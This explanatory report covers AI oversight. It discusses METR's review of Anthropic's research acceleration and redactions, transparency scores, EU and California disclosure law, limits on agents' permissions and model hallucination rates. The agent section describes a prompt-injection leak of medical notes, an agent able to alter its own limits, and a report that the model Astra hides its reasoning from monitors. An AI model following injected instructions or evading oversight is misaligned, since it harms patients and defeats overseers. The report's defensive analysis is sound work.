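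METR found that Anthropic's public report understated how much AI had accelerated the company's research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

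The wording mattered because Anthropic's safety policy includes an early warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic said in an amended securities filing on 10 November that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed.

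Most of METR's team separately estimated that in October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, so a year's progress at the earlier pace would take six months. The estimate is very uncertain, and METR would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 (about nine months) or three (four months). Its main analysis of test scores gave a factor of 1.9, but other reasonable assumptions about the tests' difficulty gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9.

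Readers cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. That reason is plausible and partly concerns safety. But the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement, which METR based on records and interviews without trying the unreleased models itself.

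Another limit is that a thorough outside review can take longer than the interval between model versions. METR's access lasted about eleven weeks, while Anthropic released version 5.2 of its models ten weeks after the system card for version 5.1.

### Transparency by year

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much developers of general-purpose models disclose. Researchers at Stanford and other universities score each company out of 100 on subjects such as training data, risk reduction and monitoring after release.

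| Edition | Companies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 |
| 2025 | 13 | 40 |

Part of the fall in 2025 comes from changes in the index. The researchers revised their criteria for the first time and added four companies (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI), all of which scored in the bottom half. xAI and Midjourney received 14 points each. Even if the other two had scored that low, the remaining nine companies would have averaged about 52, so the added companies cannot account for the whole fall.

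Some companies also disclosed less. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral's from 55 to 18. Meta published no technical report for its Llama 4 model, and Google was late with the model card and technical report for Gemini 2.5. But IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, and gave enough detail for outside researchers to replicate its training data. A company can therefore describe a general-purpose model's dataset if it chooses to. Stanford HAI concludes that disclosure depends mainly on each company's priorities, which is an argument for making disclosure compulsory.

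### Duties in the EU and California

The EU AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which legislators did not postpone when they postponed the high-risk duties. These rules have applied to new models since August 2025. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

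Developers have to prepare two main documents. The first is technical documentation, which covers the model's design, its intended and forbidden uses, how the developer trained it, where the data came from, and how much computing power and energy the training used. The EU's voluntary code of practice includes a standard form for this documentation. Companies that build products on the model receive part of the information, and regulators can ask for the rest. Developers do not have to publish the documentation.

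The second document is a public summary of the training data, based on a template from the Commission. Developers list the large public datasets they used and describe any licensed, user-supplied or AI-generated data. They also name the websites from which they collected the most text and images, normally the top 10% by volume of content. The summary gives much less information than a datasheet. A publisher could use it to find out whether a developer had copied its site, but a hospital could not use it to find out how many clinical notes the model was trained on or how good they were.

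The law identifies the most powerful models mainly by the computing power used to train them. Their developers must also assess and reduce severe risks and report serious incidents. Most developers of free, open-source models need only the training-data summary and a copyright policy.

California's law SB 53, in force since January 2026, is closer to the threshold approach. Large developers of the most powerful models must publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks, and report on each new model by the time they release it. They must tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. A violation can cost up to $1 million.

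SB 53 allows developers to redact trade secrets from what they publish. They must describe and justify the redactions as far as they can, and keep the unredacted text for five years. An investigator could therefore recover the evidence after an accident, but other readers would face the same difficulty as readers of METR's assessment. Neither law requires a developer to measure how often its model fails in a customer's application, so the hospital would still have to measure this itself.

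### Limits on what an agent can do

An agent is a model that acts through software tools, for example by sending email, running code or buying things, often in a long series of steps. Nobody can list all the situations it will meet, so it is hard to write an operational design domain (ODD) for it like a car's. Engineers can instead limit its actions, as they might for an agent that arranges appointments and orders supplies for the hospital.

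| Kind of limit | Example | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | It can read the appointment calendar but not medical notes | It misuses the calendar |
| Tool access | It can use the booking and ordering systems but not email | It books the wrong clinic |
| Spending cap | It can spend £500 a day | It wastes £500 every day until somebody notices |
| Human approval | A person must confirm each cancellation | Staff approve requests without reading them |

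Conventional software can enforce these limits, like the clock that switched off a detector at dusk. If staff check the orders every seven days, the agent can waste at most £3,500 between checks, whatever the reason for its mistakes. This guarantee fails if the agent can change its own limits, for instance because someone has stored an administrator's password where the agent can read it.

Permissions that are harmless separately can be dangerous in combination. An agent that can read medical notes, read email from strangers and send email could leak the notes if a stranger's message contained instructions to do so and the model followed them. This attack is called prompt injection. Training can make a model less likely to follow such instructions, but removing any one of the three permissions makes this leak impossible.

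Human approval is the weakest of the four limits when an agent requests it often. If an agent made 200 requests a day and each took 30 seconds to read, the reviewer would spend 100 minutes a day on them and would probably soon start to skim. Designers can keep approval effective by requiring it only for actions that are hard to reverse, such as cancelling an operation.

Agents that write software or do research need broad permissions to be useful, so developers also monitor what they do. When outside customers use Astra, OpenAI checks all of the model's tool use for signs of misaligned behaviour, which takes significant computing power. However, Android Central reports that Astra can hide its reasoning from OpenAI's internal monitors. If so, a monitor that reads the model's reasoning is less dependable than a restriction that blocks an action regardless of the model's reasons.

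Customers often cannot find out how well an agent's developer has tested it. The *2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer and colleagues, February 2026) examined public information about 30 prominent agents. Developers had published an agent-specific system card for only four. They disclosed no internal safety test results for 25 and no information about outside testing for 23. A system card for the underlying model is only a partial substitute, because the risk also depends on the tools and permissions the developer has added.

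### How often models guess

For many uses of a general-purpose model, the simplest safe fallback is to say that it does not know. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures how often they do this with factual questions. Its "hallucination rate" is

wrong answers / (wrong answers + questions the model declined to answer).

The firm reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) and figures for three other models in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026). The last two columns of the table show what the rates would mean if every model answered 600 of 1,000 questions correctly.

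| Model | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers | Share of its answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% | 236 | 28% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | 200 | 25% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 44 | 7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 16 | 3% |

If the models were equally accurate, a user of the first would therefore receive about 15 times as many wrong answers as a user of the last. But their accuracy differs, and a very cautious model might also decline questions it could have answered correctly, so a buyer should look at both figures. The firm also used different settings, running Astra and Opus at maximum effort and Carbon at high effort.

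The variation shows that leading models need not guess often. But the test covers recalled facts, whereas the hospital's model would work from notes it is given. A model that is cautious at one task may not be cautious at the other. The hospital could test this by giving the model notes that do not mention allergies, asking whether the patient has any, and counting how often it answers "none" instead of saying that the notes do not mention them.
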